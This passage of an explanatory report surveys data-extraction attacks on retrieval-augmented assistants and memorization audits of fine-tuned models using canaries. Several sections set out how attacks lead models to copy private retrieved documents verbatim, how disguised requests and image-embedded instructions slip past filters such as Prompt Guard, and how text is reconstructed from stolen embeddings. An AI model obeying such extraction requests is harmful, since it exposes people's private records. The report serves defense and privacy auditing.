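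*LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared six published attacks on fourteen language models, using four collections: scientific abstracts, medical texts, financial questions and answers, and the Enron emails. The attacker could ask 200 questions and see only the answers, without knowing how the system was built, though the general subject of the store was easy to guess.

Their main score is the number of different chunks that leaked, divided by the most that the questions could possibly have returned:

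leakage = (number of distinct leaked chunks) / (*k* × *N*),

where *k* is the number of chunks per question and *N* is the number of questions. A chunk counts as leaked if more than half of its words appear in the answer in their original order. With five chunks per question, 200 questions can return at most 1,000.

The highest score was 88.3%, for an attack called PoR on a system that used Gemini 3 Flash and the Enron emails. The score measures how efficiently an attack uses its questions, not the share of the store it extracts. In this case, it means about 883 emails out of 577,401, or 0.15%. The same number of chunks would be nearly a quarter of the medical collection, which has only 3,633 documents. To estimate how much it could lose, an agency also needs to consider the size of the store and how many questions a user can ask. In a longer run, PoR's coverage rose from 30.4% after 500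 questions to 62.7% after 2,000 and 83.7% after 6,000, apparently as a share of the whole store.

Some results on the Enron emails show how much the outcome depends on the combination of attack and model. PoR builds its questions from keywords in earlier answers, RAG-Thief builds them from passages it has already obtained, and TGTB uses questions that don't depend on the answers. "Coverage" is the number of distinct chunks that reached the prompt, as a share of the same maximum. "Compliance" is the share of questions whose answers reproduced at least one retrieved chunk.

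| Attack | Model | Coverage | Compliance | Coverage × compliance | Measured leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoR | Gemini 3 Flash | 88.4% | 100% | 88.4% | 88.3% |
| PoR | GPT-5.1 | 85.7% | 99.0% | 84.8% | 83.2% |
| PoR | DeepSeek-V3 | 75.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| RAG-Thief | GPT-5.1 | 57.6% | 4.0% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| RAG-Thief | DeepSeek-V3 | 74.8% | 97.3% | 72.8% | 64.4% |
| TGTB | GPT-5.1 | 87.0% | 84.5% | 73.5% | 69.5% |

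On DeepSeek-V3, leakage was 6.8% under the PoR attack and 64.4% under RAG-Thief, although the two attacks reached almost the same number of chunks. Nearly all of the difference came from whether the model followed the attacker's command, which depended on how the command was worded. GPT-5.1 showed the opposite pattern. A tester who tried only RAG-Thief on GPT-5.1 would report 3.3% leakage from a system that leaks 83.2% under another attack.

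Zhang and colleagues found that multiplying coverage by compliance usually gives a figure close to the measured leakage. For TGTB on GPT-5.1, the product is 84.5% × 87.0% = 73.5%, four points above the measured 69.5%. Builders can use the two rates to decide whether to work on coverage or compliance. Most of these attacks already achieve high coverage, so a system that looked safe can start leaking as soon as its model begins to obey a new phrasing.

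The rule overestimates leakage when a model copies only some of the retrieved chunks, because a question counts towards compliance if even one of its five chunks comes out. The rule works when a model obeys a command to copy everything, since it then tends to copy all five. When Zhang and colleagues used questions from a standard search benchmark on the scientific collection, Qwen-3-32B had a compliance of 26.0% and a coverage of 82.8%, whose product predicts leakage of 21.5%. The measured leakage was 5.9%, or 59 chunks from 52 successful questions, so the model was typically reproducing about one chunk at a time.

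### Why better models can leak more

A model treats a request to copy out the retrieved text like any other instruction. Zhang and colleagues compared how often models complied with the attacks with their scores on IFEval, a standard test of whether a model follows checkable instructions. The correlation was 0.578, so the ability to follow instructions accounts for about a third of the variation in compliance between models.

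This leaves plenty of room for other causes. GPT-5.1 and Qwen-3-235B have similar IFEval scores (86.3% and 85.2%), but in the TGTB attack on the Enron store, GPT-5.1 complied with 84.5% of the requests and Qwen-3-235B with 0.5%. Developers also train models to refuse some requests, and a model that follows instructions well should also follow the builder's instruction to keep the documents private.

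In *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025), earlier attacks extracted nothing from a system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but an attack that used other language models to refine its wording extracted 35% of the data. Telling the model not to disclose its documents completely defeated many of the earlier attacks, but not this one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now an old model, and the 35% figure is weak evidence about its successors. Still, the result is a reason not to treat repeated refusals as proof that a model won't disclose its documents.

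Making answers more faithful can also increase leakage. Builders want a RAG system's answers to contain only claims that the retrieved text supports, and the safest way to do that is to copy the text. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on the financial collection with a plain retriever, Gemma-3-27B scored 91.9% for faithfulness and 48.0% for leakage, while o4-mini scored 69.0% and 8.3%. The two measures rose together across configurations, and summarizing the chunks tended to lower both.

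But a model can be faithful to its sources without copying them. On the medical collection, Kimi-K2 was slightly more faithful than Qwen-3-32B (79.2% against 75.8%) and leaked a third as much (5.1% against 15.4%). Builders can look for a model that restates its sources accurately in its own words.

Improvements to search can also help an attacker. A rewriter, for example, turns the user's question into several variants before the search, which helps a badly worded question, or a badly worded attack, find the right documents. In the benchmark-question tests, adding a rewriter raised coverage from 52% to about 69% on the medical collection and from 84% to about 89% on the financial one, but coverage on the scientific collection fell from 83% to about 79%.

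### Questions that look ordinary

Most of the published attacks openly ask for verbatim text, so a natural defense is a filter that spots such requests before they reach the system. Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1-mini as the filter, DeepSeek-V3 as the model and the financial collection as the store. The six attacks leaked between 7.3% and 57.5% without the filter and at most 2.0% with it.

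They then disguised the command as a routine data-handling task, and leakage past the filter reached 59.6%, slightly above the 57.5% measured on the same questions with an open command and no filter. Two specialised detectors from Meta did no better. Prompt Guard caught most of the open requests but let through as much as 52.1% when the attacker used a disguise. Llama Guard, which moderates inputs and outputs, had little effect even on open requests, presumably because a request to copy a document doesn't look like harmful content.

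A second filter, which compared the answer with the retrieved text and blocked close matches, brought the highest figure down to 30.0%. Part of the reason it missed so much may be the way it measured similarity. It used an F-score, which averages the share of the source that appears in the answer with the share of the answer that comes from the source. If the answer reproduces one of five equally long chunks in full, and the filter compares it with all five together, those shares are 20% and 100%, and the F-score is

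2 × 0.2 × 1 / (0.2 + 1) = 0.33.

The filter's limit was 0.5, so a complete letter would get through.

An attacker can also extract a document by asking ordinary questions, without a command to copy text. If an employee asks when a colleague is due back, why her leave was extended and who approved it, each answer may be short and in the assistant's own words, but together they reveal what the letter says. IKEA, one of the six attacks in *LeakDojo*, originally worked this way. To compare it with the others, Zhang and colleagues added a command to copy text, so its scores in their tests don't measure how much natural questions can extract. A score based on matching words would also miss most of a paraphrased letter.

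An attacker can also put the request for documents in an image. In *Walking the Embedding Space*, Jica, Satvaty and colleagues (2026) attacked systems that retrieve and return pictures. They put the instruction inside an uploaded image, where filters that read only text would not find it, and sent an innocuous written request with it. In a single run of 2,500 queries, they reconstructed up to 611 radiology images, 566 scanned documents or 416 general-purpose pictures, depending on the store. Systems that return images are still uncommon, but many offices have large stores of scanned letters, and a builder who adds image uploads to an assistant should check that its filters cover the uploaded images.

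### Recovering text from stolen embeddings

All of these attacks go through the assistant, but someone who steals the index doesn't need the assistant. Many vector databases store the text of each chunk next to its embedding, so the thief can read it directly. Some builders store the text elsewhere and assume that the embeddings alone are useless.

An attacker can reconstruct text from stolen embeddings, because an embedding has to carry most of a text's meaning to be useful for search. The attacker first runs many public texts through the same embedding model, then trains an inversion model on the resulting pairs to predict a text from its embedding. The first guess at a document chunk is usually rough, so for several rounds the attacker embeds the latest guess, compares the result with the stolen embedding, and has the inversion model revise the wording to bring the two closer.

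In the 2023 paper *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, John Morris and colleagues used this method to recover 92% of 32-token passages exactly. Thirty-two tokens is only a sentence or two, and longer chunks are harder to recover because an embedding of the same size has to represent more words. Chakraborttii and colleagues got much patchier recovery from deleted embeddings, which is probably a better guide to what happens when the text doesn't suit the inversion model.

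Keeping the embedding model secret protects an organisation's documents less than it once did. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes a way to translate embeddings from an unknown model into the format of a known one without any matching pairs of texts. The translated embeddings revealed some of what the underlying documents were about.

The attacker may not need an inversion model to recover a form letter. A former employee with a copy of the agency's standard letter for extended medical leave could write 1,200 versions, one for each person on the staff list, embed them all and see which is closest to a stolen embedding. This works best if the rest of the wording is known, since an unfamiliar paragraph could shift the embedding more than a change of name does. The most standardized records in the store, including many personnel records, are therefore the easiest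 to guess.

### Protections built into retrieval

The most dependable protection is to keep forbidden chunks out of the prompt. Each chunk carries a list of the people or groups who may read it, and the system searches only the chunks the current user may read. In the product rule, this sets coverage of the forbidden chunks to zero, so it no longer matters how readily the model follows commands or how cleverly someone words them.

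A system can also run the search and then discard any chunks the user may not read. This protects the text just as well, provided it happens before the prompt is assembled, but the answers get worse. If an employee may read one chunk in ten and the retriever returns twenty, about two will remain on average, and sometimes none will. The experiments with refusals suggest that putting every chunk in the prompt and telling the model which ones not to reveal gives much weaker protection.

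A permission filter relies on existing permissions, so if those are wrong, it can expose documents without any attack. It also has to cover every way content reaches the user, including saved answers. If the assistant saves an answer it gave to a personnel manager and reuses it for the next person who asks the same question, neither the search nor the filter runs. It is safer to leave out records that hardly any of the assistant's users need. According to Office365ITPros, administrators can use Restricted Content Discovery to hide entire SharePoint sites from Copilot in Microsoft 365.

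Another defense is a similarity threshold, which makes the retriever drop any chunk that falls below a minimum similarity to the question. Without one, the retriever normally returns the nearest chunks even if none is very near. Qi and colleagues explain that a threshold works against attacks that use questions so wide-ranging that they no longer resemble anything a real user would ask. If the threshold is too strict, the system also loses documents that are moderately relevant to a legitimate question.

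Thresholds have not worked well in experiments. Zhang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.75 in all their main experiments, including the one that leaked 88.3%. PoR takes its keywords from the store's own documents, so its questions are highly relevant to them. In tests by He and colleagues, thresholds reduced the leakage from their attack but did not stop it. A threshold also cannot stop the employee who asks about parental leave from getting her colleague's letter, because the letter is similar to the question.

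Diluting the store with public documents has the same weakness. The retriever chooses chunks that match the question, so making nine chunks in ten public doesn't necessarily reduce private results to one in ten. A general question about leave may now bring up a public leaflet instead of the letter, which makes accidental leaks less likely. But a question that includes the colleague's name will still find her letter, however many leaflets are in the store. A related idea is to mix the original documents with sanitized copies, but as Yao, Rabbani and Li (2026) point out in *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection*, somebody first has to identify every private detail.

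Yao and colleagues propose randomising the search. They multiply every embedding, in the store and in the question, by the same secret matrix *R* of random numbers, which shortens each embedding to *k* = 100 numbers (*k* here is not the number of chunks). Each entry of *R* has mean zero and variance 1/*k*. For any embedding *x*, the squared length of *Rx* then equals that of *x* on average, with a typical error of √(2/*k*), or about 14%. The same holds for the difference between two embeddings, so chunks far from the question stay far away, but chunks that were almost equally close may change places.

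They compared this with two methods based on differential privacy. One adds noise to the shortened embeddings. The other, by Koga and colleagues, divides the retrieved documents into fifty groups, has the model propose the next token from each group, and takes a noisy vote. The attacker could ask each question ten times. On the Enron emails, the researchers counted leaked email addresses, phone numbers and web links. On a set of European Court of Human Rights cases, they used Qwen3-4B as the model, measured the leakage rate and scored the answers out of 100.

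| Method | Enron: items leaked | Court cases: leakage | Court cases: answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with no store | 0 | 2.0% | 90.2 |
| Ordinary RAG | 217 | 21.3% | 97.3 |
| Random projection | 3 | 2.1% | 95.4 |
| Noisy embeddings, ε = 1 | 0 | 25.4% | 85.3 |
| Noisy embeddings, ε = 20 | 5 | 15.1% | 85.2 |
| Noisy vote, ε = 1 | 0 | 2.8% | 88.4 |
| Noisy vote, ε = 20 | 9 | 3.3% | 94.3 |

The model scored 90.2 on the court cases with no store, so retrieval added only about seven points. Adding noise to the embeddings pushed the score below 90.2, and at ε = 1 the system leaked more than ordinary RAG did. The noise protects the embeddings, but once the search has picked a document, its text goes into the prompt unchanged.

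The noisy vote protects the text because a fact that appears in one document can influence only one group in fifty, and the noise easily hides a single vote. The method works for questions that many documents answer the same way, such as how managers usually handle requests for leave, but not for an employee who wants to know what her own letter says. Differential privacy rules out that kind of answer by definition, so a better implementation wouldn't help.

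Random projection has the best figures in the table, but it is hard to see why it should work so well. It changes which document the search returns but leaves that document's text intact. In a store full of personnel letters, the nearest neighbour of one letter is another letter, so an attacker who doesn't mind whose data comes out should lose little from the change. Yao and colleagues offer no formal privacy guarantee. Their Enron result comes from GPT-2, which was not trained to follow instructions, and they exclude attackers who can see the embeddings or the projection matrix. Until someone repeats the test with current models and attacks designed with the projection in mind, an agency has little reason to use it in place of a permission filter.

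## How does a canary test measure leakage from a fine-tuned model?

A permission filter can keep a letter out of a prompt, but it can't stop a model from repeating a letter it learned during fine-tuning. Counting the real names a fine-tuned model reproduces doesn't measure how much it memorized, because it may have guessed some of them, as Szep and colleagues' base models did. In a canary test, testers invent random secrets, called canaries, then add some to the training data and leave the others out as controls. The model can only guess the controls, so the difference between its results on the two groups measures memorization.

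Carlini, Liu and colleagues introduced the method in *The Secret Sharer* (2018), which they presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2019. They used the method on Smart Compose, a Google feature that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email and whose model was trained on the emails of millions of people.

### Planting the canaries

Suppose the agency is about to fine-tune a model on its personnel letters. The test has six steps.

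1. Write a few thousand artificial letters, each about an invented employee with a random four-digit case code.
2. Assign each letter at random to the planted set or the control set.
3. Mix the planted letters into the real fine-tuning data, and keep the control letters out.
4. Fine-tune the model with the settings intended for the real system.
5. Query the finished model about every canary and score both sets in the same way.
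6. Compare the two sets of scores.

Random assignment keeps the comparison fair. If the planted letters were all about parental leave and the controls were all about travel, a difference in scores might reflect only the topic. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, point out that membership tests on language models have often succeeded because of such differences. Noor and colleagues compared their planted and control secrets and found no significant difference in length or in the mix of email addresses and phone numbers.

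The settings need to match because they can greatly change the result. When Panda and colleagues raised the learning rate for Llama-3.2-1B from 0.00002 to 0.00005, the share of planted canaries they could identify at a 1% false positive rate rose from 28.2% to 54.6%.

Carlini and colleagues train a separate test model for the canaries. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, prefer to plant them in the run that produces the final model. This avoids a second training run and tests the model that people will use. The drawback is that the final model also learns from some fictional letters. In the main experiments by Mitchell and colleagues, ten copies of each of 3,000 canaries took up 6.4% of the training data. They chose this amount to get a clear signal and expect that a real system would use fewer canaries.

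Older audits planted one canary at a time and retrained the model hundreds or thousands of times, with and without it. Planting many canaries in one run takes far less computation, but they can interfere with each other. If two invented letters are very similar, planting one also makes the other more familiar to the model, even if the other is a control. The gap between the planted and control sets then shrinks, and the test understates the leakage. In *Detectability without Interference*, Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) got higher leakage estimates by designing canaries that strongly affect their own scores and barely affect each other's. They tested this only on small image classifiers, so it isn't clear how much it would help with a language model. Still, the agency has good reason to vary the wording of its canaries.

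### Exposure

Exposure measures how highly the model ranks a planted secret among all the secrets that could have been in its place:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret).

A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values. The tester takes a planted letter, replaces its code with each value from 0000 to 9999 in turn, and has the model compute the probability of each version. If the version with the true code is the most probable, the code's rank is 1.

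| Rank of the true code | Exposure in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.29 |
| 10 | 9.97 |
| 100 | 6.64 |
| 1,000 | 3.32 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0 |

Carlini and colleagues derived the score from the number of guesses an attacker would need. Without the model, an attacker trying codes at random needs about 5,000 guesses on average. With the model, the attacker can try the codes from most to least probable, so the number of guesses equals the true code's rank. A rank of 100 therefore reduces the number of guesses by a factor of 50, and log₂ 50 is 5.64. The definition adds one bit for mathematical convenience, which gives a score of 6.64, and each further bit halves the number of guesses.

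Because of the added bit, a model that has memorized nothing doesn't score zero. Its canaries rank at random, so their median exposure is about 1. The average is higher, about 1.44, because a few canaries rank near the top by luck and the logarithm gives them a lot of weight. Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, recommends the median for this reason and calculates that a quarter of the canaries will have an exposure above 2 by chance alone.

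Ranking a secret against every possible candidate is easy for four digits but slow for longer secrets. Testers can instead rank it against a sample, such as the control canaries, but the sample size limits the exposure they can measure. With the 1,000 controls that Noor and colleagues used, a secret that ranks above all of them has an exposure of 9.97 bits, although it might have scored far higher against a full list. Exposures from two tests are comparable only if the candidate sets are the same size.

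### Why the top-ranked secret may never appear

A rank of 1 means that the true code is more probable than any other single code, but the model still may not write it. Carlini and colleagues planted a sentence containing the random number 281265017 in a collection of financial news. In the model trained on that collection, the number ranked first among a billion possible numbers and was about fifteen times as probable as the runner-up, which differed by one digit. Yet when the model continued the sentence from just before the number, the most likely next digit was 0, not 2.

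This happens because a model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a first digit is the total probability of all the codes that begin with it. Suppose the true code is 2741 and the model gives it a probability of 3%. The other 999 codes that begin with 2 have 0.008% each, so the total for 2 is about 11%. If the thousand codes that begin with 0 have 0.015% each, the total for 0 is 15%. The true code is 200 times as probable as any code that starts with 0, but greedy decoding picks 0 first and can't go back. Someone who knew that the code began with 2 would get the rest of it.

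The model may also be more likely to write something other than a code. In the Smart Compose test, a canary planted 10,000 times among more than a billion word sequences reached an exposure of only about 10. The model was roughly a thousand times more likely to produce it than a random phrase of the same kind, but it was still very unlikely to suggest it, and the researchers' extraction methods were far from finding it.

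Noor and colleagues measured how well exposure predicts which planted secrets an attacker can extract. Across all their models trained without differential privacy, they extracted 3,613 planted secrets in 19,200 attempts. A randomly chosen extracted secret had higher exposure than a randomly chosen unextracted one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A specialised membership score did worse, at 54%. Exposure is therefore a sensitive way to detect that training on a secret left a trace, but a tester who wants to know whether the secret can be extracted has to try extracting it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study that uses four-digit codes, reports exposure and actual recovery separately for the same reason.

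### Comparing the model with its former self

Exposure needs a list of candidates, which is easy to write for a code but not for a whole letter. Mitchell and colleagues instead compare the probability of the entire canary *c* before and after fine-tuning:

*s*(*c*) = log Pr(*c* | fine-tuned model) − log Pr(*c* | original model).

A text's likelihood-ratio score is its log-probability under the fine-tuned model minus its log-probability under the model before fine-tuning. The subtraction corrects for the fact that some texts are probable anyway. Suppose fine-tuning raises the log-probability of a bland sentence about the minutes of a meeting from −20 to −18, and that of a strange sentence from −90 to −60. The bland sentence is still far more probable, but it scores only 2, while the strange one scores 30, which suggests that the model has memorized the strange one.

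The control canaries are still necessary because fine-tuning teaches the model how the agency writes letters, which makes every such letter more probable, including ones the model has never seen. A score of 30 is evidence of memorization only if the controls score much lower. The method also requires the model's token probabilities. The agency has these if it runs the model itself, but a commercial provider may not supply them.

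To test whether an attacker could recover the text, Mitchell and colleagues use what they call reconstruction lift. They give the model the first 50 tokens of a canary and let it write the next 10 by greedy decoding. They then count how many edits (tokens added, removed or replaced) would turn the result into the true ending. For a limit of *d* edits,

lift = (planted canaries completed within *d* edits) − (control canaries completed within *d* edits).

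If the model completes 400 of the planted canaries and 25 of the controls, the lift is 375.

### A single number for leakage

A tester turns the likelihood-ratio scores into guesses about membership by picking a threshold and labeling every canary above it as planted. The true positive rate among the planted canaries and the false positive rate among the controls both depend on the threshold, so two testers can report quite different figures for the same model. Mitchell and colleagues summarize the rates in one number, μ, which comes from a version of differential privacy based on bell curves.

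Imagine that the control scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the planted scores follow the same curve shifted to the right by μ. Write Φ(*z*) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. With a threshold at τ, the rates are

false positive rate = Φ(−τ) and true positive rate = Φ(μ − τ).

Applying the inverse function Φ⁻¹ to both sides gives −τ for the first and μ − τ for the second. Subtracting removes the threshold:

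μ = Φ⁻¹(true positive rate) − Φ⁻¹(false positive rate).

For rates of 75% and 25%, μ is 0.674 − (−0.674) = 1.35. Mitchell and colleagues treat anything above 1.35 as concerning leakage. A test that catches 16% of the planted canaries with a false positive rate of 1% has the same μ. With 3,000 canaries in each set, that test would identify about 490 planted ones and raise 30 false alarms.

Actual scores don't follow perfect bell curves, so μ varies somewhat with the threshold. Mitchell and colleagues report the largest value, ignoring thresholds that leave fewer than 30 canaries on either side. The largest of many noisy values is usually above zero, so a small positive μ can arise by chance. They also adjust the rates slightly to keep them from being exactly 0 or 1, which would make μ infinite. With 3,000 canaries in each set, a perfect test then gives 7.17. With 300, it would give about 5.9,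 so this upper limit depends on the number of canaries and not on the model.

Exposure can be converted into rates as well. Suppose the median exposure of the planted canaries is 3 bits. If the tester sets the threshold at the median canary, half the planted canaries pass it by definition. An exposure of 3 means that one candidate in eight does as well, so the false positive rate is 12.5%. In its strictest form, with δ = 0, differential privacy limits the ratio of the two rates to *e*^ε. The ratio here is 4, so ε must be at least ln 4, or about 1.39. Jagielski gives the general rule as

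ε ≥ ln 2 × (median exposure − 1).

Before relying on this bound, a tester has to allow for sampling error and, if the training data contained several copies of each canary, divide the bound by the number of copies. The result is a lower bound on leakage, so a better test might show that the model leaks more.

### Choosing the canaries

The amount of leakage a test detects depends heavily on which canaries the testers plant. Mitchell and colleagues compared several canary designs on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They fine-tuned it on the Enron emails with LoRA, in a single pass, using 3,000 planted and 3,000 control canaries for each design. Fine-tuning took four hours on 32 chips, and scoring the canaries took about ten minutes.

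| Canary | How they made it |
|---|---|
| Random | 60 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 260,000 |
| Templated | A fixed form filled with an invented name, age, address, job and phone number |
| Rare word pair | Two tokens that each appear once in the training data but never together, repeated 30 times |
| Real email | An Enron email held back from training and unlike any other in the collection |
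| Real opening, unlikely ending | 30 tokens of a held-back email, then 30 improbable ones written by a model |
| High-temperature synthetic | An email that a model wrote in the style of an energy company, with extra randomness |

The last design relies on temperature (*T*), a setting that controls how random a model's choice of each token is. The software raises every token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 2 changes them to 75% and 25%. In this experiment, the canaries look like normal office emails at a temperature of 0.8. At 2 they start sensibly and then become incoherent, and at 3 they are mostly a jumble of words and scripts. Since the model writes the canaries from a general description of the data, nobody has to look at the private records to make them, and testers can read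 them freely.

High-temperature canaries gave the strongest signal in membership tests, and at the highest temperatures Mitchell and colleagues could perfectly distinguish planted canaries from controls. For reconstruction, lower-temperature canaries (0.8 to 1.5) worked best and beat all the older designs.

Unusual canaries are easier to detect with the likelihood-ratio score, but fairly ordinary ones are easier for the model to write out, because the two tests depend on different changes in probability. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of a bizarre token from one in a million to one in a hundred. This adds ln 10,000, or 9.2, to the score, which is excellent evidence that the model saw the token in training. But greedy decoding will almost certainly pick another token, because this one still has a probability of only 1%. If an ordinary word instead goes from 30% to 60%, the score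 rises by just 0.7, but greedy decoding is now certain to pick that word.

Completely random canaries did worse than high-temperature ones unless the training data contained 30 copies of each. A LoRA update has limited capacity, and a string of unrelated tokens uses a lot of it. Mitchell and colleagues varied this capacity on the smaller Gemma 3 1B. With the smallest updates, the best canaries for membership tests had temperatures of 0.8 to 1.0, and the best temperature rose to 2 with larger updates. When they trained all the weights, random canaries were as easy to identify as any others. An agency that changes its training method may therefore need to change its canaries.

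A poor choice can make a leaky model look safe. Panda and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on a set of conversations, with canaries that each consisted of an ordinary text followed by one secret token. The secret was either a random token, one that was rare in the training data, one that rarely follows the token before it, or a new token added to the vocabulary for the purpose. These are the true positive rates for four of the models, at a false positive rate of 1%:

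| Model | Random token | Rare token | Rare pairing | New token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4.4% | 11.4% | 20.2% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.2% | 15.0% | 19.2% | 49.6% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 40.6% | 49.2% | 50.8% | 43.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.2% | 49.6% | 52.4% | 28.2% |

A test that uses random tokens on Qwen2.5-0.5B detects 4.2% of the planted canaries, so a tester might conclude that the model memorizes very little. Using new tokens raises the detection rate nearly twelvefold. Random tokens are often common ones, so the rest of the training data also affects their probability and makes the canary's effect harder to detect. New tokens avoid this interference because they appear only in canaries.

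Panda and colleagues think this explains why developers who planted random canaries in their models reported little memorization, while outside researchers kept extracting real training text from large models. The researchers were looking for the text that was easiest to extract, and the developers' canaries were harder to extract than that.

No canary design works best for every model, though. New tokens were the best choice for Qwen2.5-0.5B and the worst for Llama-3.2-1B. Personnel letters also contain nothing like them, so they measure how badly the training process could leak in an extreme case, not how likely it is to reveal Ms Okafor's leave. Templated letters are closer to what the agency wants to protect, but they may miss leakage that a stronger canary would find. It therefore makes sense to plant more than one kind.

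The choice of canary matters even when training includes some protection. Mitchell and colleagues trained Gemma 3 1B with differential privacy but with so little noise that the formal guarantee was practically meaningless. With one copy of each canary, only the synthetic ones produced a μ above 1.35, so a tester who used any of the older designs would have had no warning. Panda and colleagues found a similar gap on GPT-2 small, which they trained with a guarantee of ε = 4. On average across four set-ups, random canaries gave a lower bound on ε of 0.09, while new tokens gave one of 0.97. The difference between 0.97 and 4 could mean that the guarantee is conservative or that the attack is still too weak, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

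### Auditing synthetic data

Some organisations don't release the fine-tuned model and instead share artificial records that it writes. The agency might do this to give a contractor 100,000 realistic personnel letters without handing over any real ones. An attacker then sees only the letters and can't query the model or look up its probabilities.

Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, showed that text generated by a fine-tuned model can reveal which texts were in its training set. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on film reviews, news articles and pairs of sentences, had it generate new ones, and counted how often one word followed another in the output. From these counts they estimated the probability of each canary. A planted canary scored higher than a control canary up to 74% of the time for the reviews, 68% for the news and 77% for the sentence pairs. A canary needed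 8 to 16 times as many copies in the training data to be as easy to detect from the generated text as with access to the model.

Training on a canary slightly changed which words appeared together in the synthetic text, but searching that text for the canary itself would have found almost nothing. On average, 4.9 of the four-word sequences in a 50-word canary appeared somewhere in the synthetic reviews when the canary was in the training data, compared with 4.1 when it wasn't. Eight-word sequences hardly ever appeared in either case.

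Very strange canaries work badly here. The model memorizes them but is unlikely to write anything like them when asked for a film review, so they leave little trace in the output. Meeus and colleagues therefore gave their canaries an ordinary opening that the model might well produce and an unusual ending that it would memorize. On the reviews, this raised the success rate from 67% to 76%, only slightly above the 74% reached by fully ordinary canaries.

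Mitchell and colleagues developed a stronger audit. They fine-tune a second copy of the original model on the synthetic data, then run the usual membership test on that copy with the original planted and control canaries. The second copy was not trained on the canaries themselves, so if it assigns higher probability to the planted ones than to the controls, the information must have reached it through the synthetic text. Training on the whole collection combines many traces that are too faint to detect in any single synthetic email.

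They tested this on 100,000 synthetic emails generated by the fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B. The number of copies is how many times each canary appeared in the first model's training data.

| Canary | μ, ten copies | True positive rate at 1% false positives, ten copies | μ, three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.61 | 2.4% | Not tested |
| Real email | 1.45 | 12.3% | Not tested |
| Real opening, unlikely ending | 2.04 | 17.2% | 0.39 |
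| Synthetic, temperature 0.8 | 1.87 | 17.2% | 0.70 |
| Synthetic, temperature 1.5 | 2.21 | 20.8% | 0.57 |
| Synthetic, temperature 2 | 2.50 | 32.7% | 0.36 |
| Synthetic, temperature 3 | 2.52 | 24.3% | 0.26 |

Counting word pairs, as Meeus and colleagues did, never gave a μ above 0.27 on the same data, which is close to what chance could produce. They had got better results partly by training several extra models for comparison. An agency that relied on simple counts from one set of synthetic letters would probably have called the set safe.

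With ten copies of each canary, the strangest synthetic emails gave the highest μ, but with three copies the order reversed and the most ordinary ones gave the highest. In the table, temperatures of 2 and 3 have almost the same μ, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the test catches a third of the planted canaries at temperature 2 and only a quarter at temperature 3. If the scores followed the ideal bell curves, the test would catch 57% at a μ of 2.50. A report that gives μ should therefore also give the true positive rate at a low false positive rate.

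Attacks were still much stronger with access to the model itself than with the synthetic emails, so keeping the model private does give some protection. But Mitchell and colleagues could reconstruct the endings of some canaries from the second model, so synthetic data isn't automatically safe to publish. Differential privacy may help, since Meeus and colleagues' attack did no better than chance when they fine-tuned with ε = 8. However, they tested this on unusual canaries with no ordinary opening, which were already hard to detect without differential privacy, at 53% to 65%.

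In *Phantoms and Disclosures*, Amin, Das and colleagues (2026) audit synthetic data without planting canaries. They split the real records at random and generate the synthetic data from only one part. They then search the output for details that belong to very few people, such as a phone number that appears in one person's records. Some matches, which they call phantom disclosures, will be with people whose records the generator never used. In a set of financial records, 271 of the 763 apparent disclosures of personal data were phantoms.

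The held-back records serve as control canaries, so the agency doesn't have to design any. It also doesn't need access to the model. The search also finds real details in the synthetic letters, which a canary test cannot do, and the agency can review each one before deciding whether to release the data.

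## How far can a canary result be trusted?

A canary test measures how well a model memorizes the canaries. The agency can't assume that the model memorizes its personnel letters equally well, because small choices in the design of a canary can move its exposure from chance level to the maximum. Schwarzschild and colleagues studied four such choices: whether the training input contains the secret, how often the canary appears, when it appears, and which other canaries appear with it.

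### A secret the model can see and one it can't

One of their main experiments used GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and Banking77, a public set of questions that customers send to a bank. Fine-tuning taught the model to sort the questions by what the customer wanted and raised its accuracy from 56.1% to about 93%. The researchers made each canary by adding an invented customer name and a random four-digit reference code to an ordinary question. They planted 64 canaries in place of ordinary examples, so the training set stayed at 10,003 examples however often each canary appeared.

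The correct response always contained the code, and the researchers computed the loss only on the response. In the input, the customer's message showed the code in one version, an encoded form of it in another, and neither in a third. After training, the researchers hid the code in every case and measured exposure, which here compares the true code with all 10,000 possible codes.

When the code was visible in training, median exposure was below 1.2 even after 64 appearances of each canary, compared with 0.98 for a model trained without canaries. When the researchers removed the code from the input, the median reached the ceiling of 13.29 by 16 appearances. The visible-code result comes from a single training run, but a financial question-answering task gave a similar result. There, Qwen3-14B was trained on each visible code 512 times in each of three runs, and its median exposure was 0.87.

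The two versions had identical responses, so a tester who checked only what the model had learned to write would have expected the same leakage from both.

### Why copying a secret doesn't teach recall

A model can lower its loss on a code that is visible in the message by copying it. If the code is missing from the message, the model has to connect it with something that is there, such as the customer's name.

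In a rough calculation, if the model gives the correct token a probability *p*, training raises that token's score by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*. For a hidden code, the model starts with about one chance in ten of guessing each digit, so 1 − *p* is about 0.9. For a visible code that the model already copies with a probability of 0.999, it is 0.001. Sixty-four appearances of the visible code therefore add up to 0.064, less than a tenth of the effect of one appearance of a hidden code. Even that small effect may only make the model better at copying.

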